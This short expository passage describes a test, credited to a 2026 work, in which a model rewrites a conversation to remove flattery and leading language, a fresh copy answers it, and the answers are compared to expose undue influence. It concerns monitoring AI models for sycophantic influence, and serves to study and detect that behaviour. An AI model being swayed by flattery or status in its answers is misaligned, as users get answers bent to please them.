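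Rewriting can help build such tests without changing what the deployed model sees. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a model to remove flattery, status and leading language from a conversation while keeping every fact that bears on the answer. A fresh copy of the model answers the rewritten version, and comparing its answer with the original can expose undue influence. The rewriter's instructions include the warning "Do not mechanically strip context". If the rewriter wrongly removes a fact, the comparison may be misleading, but the user still gets an answer based on the full request.
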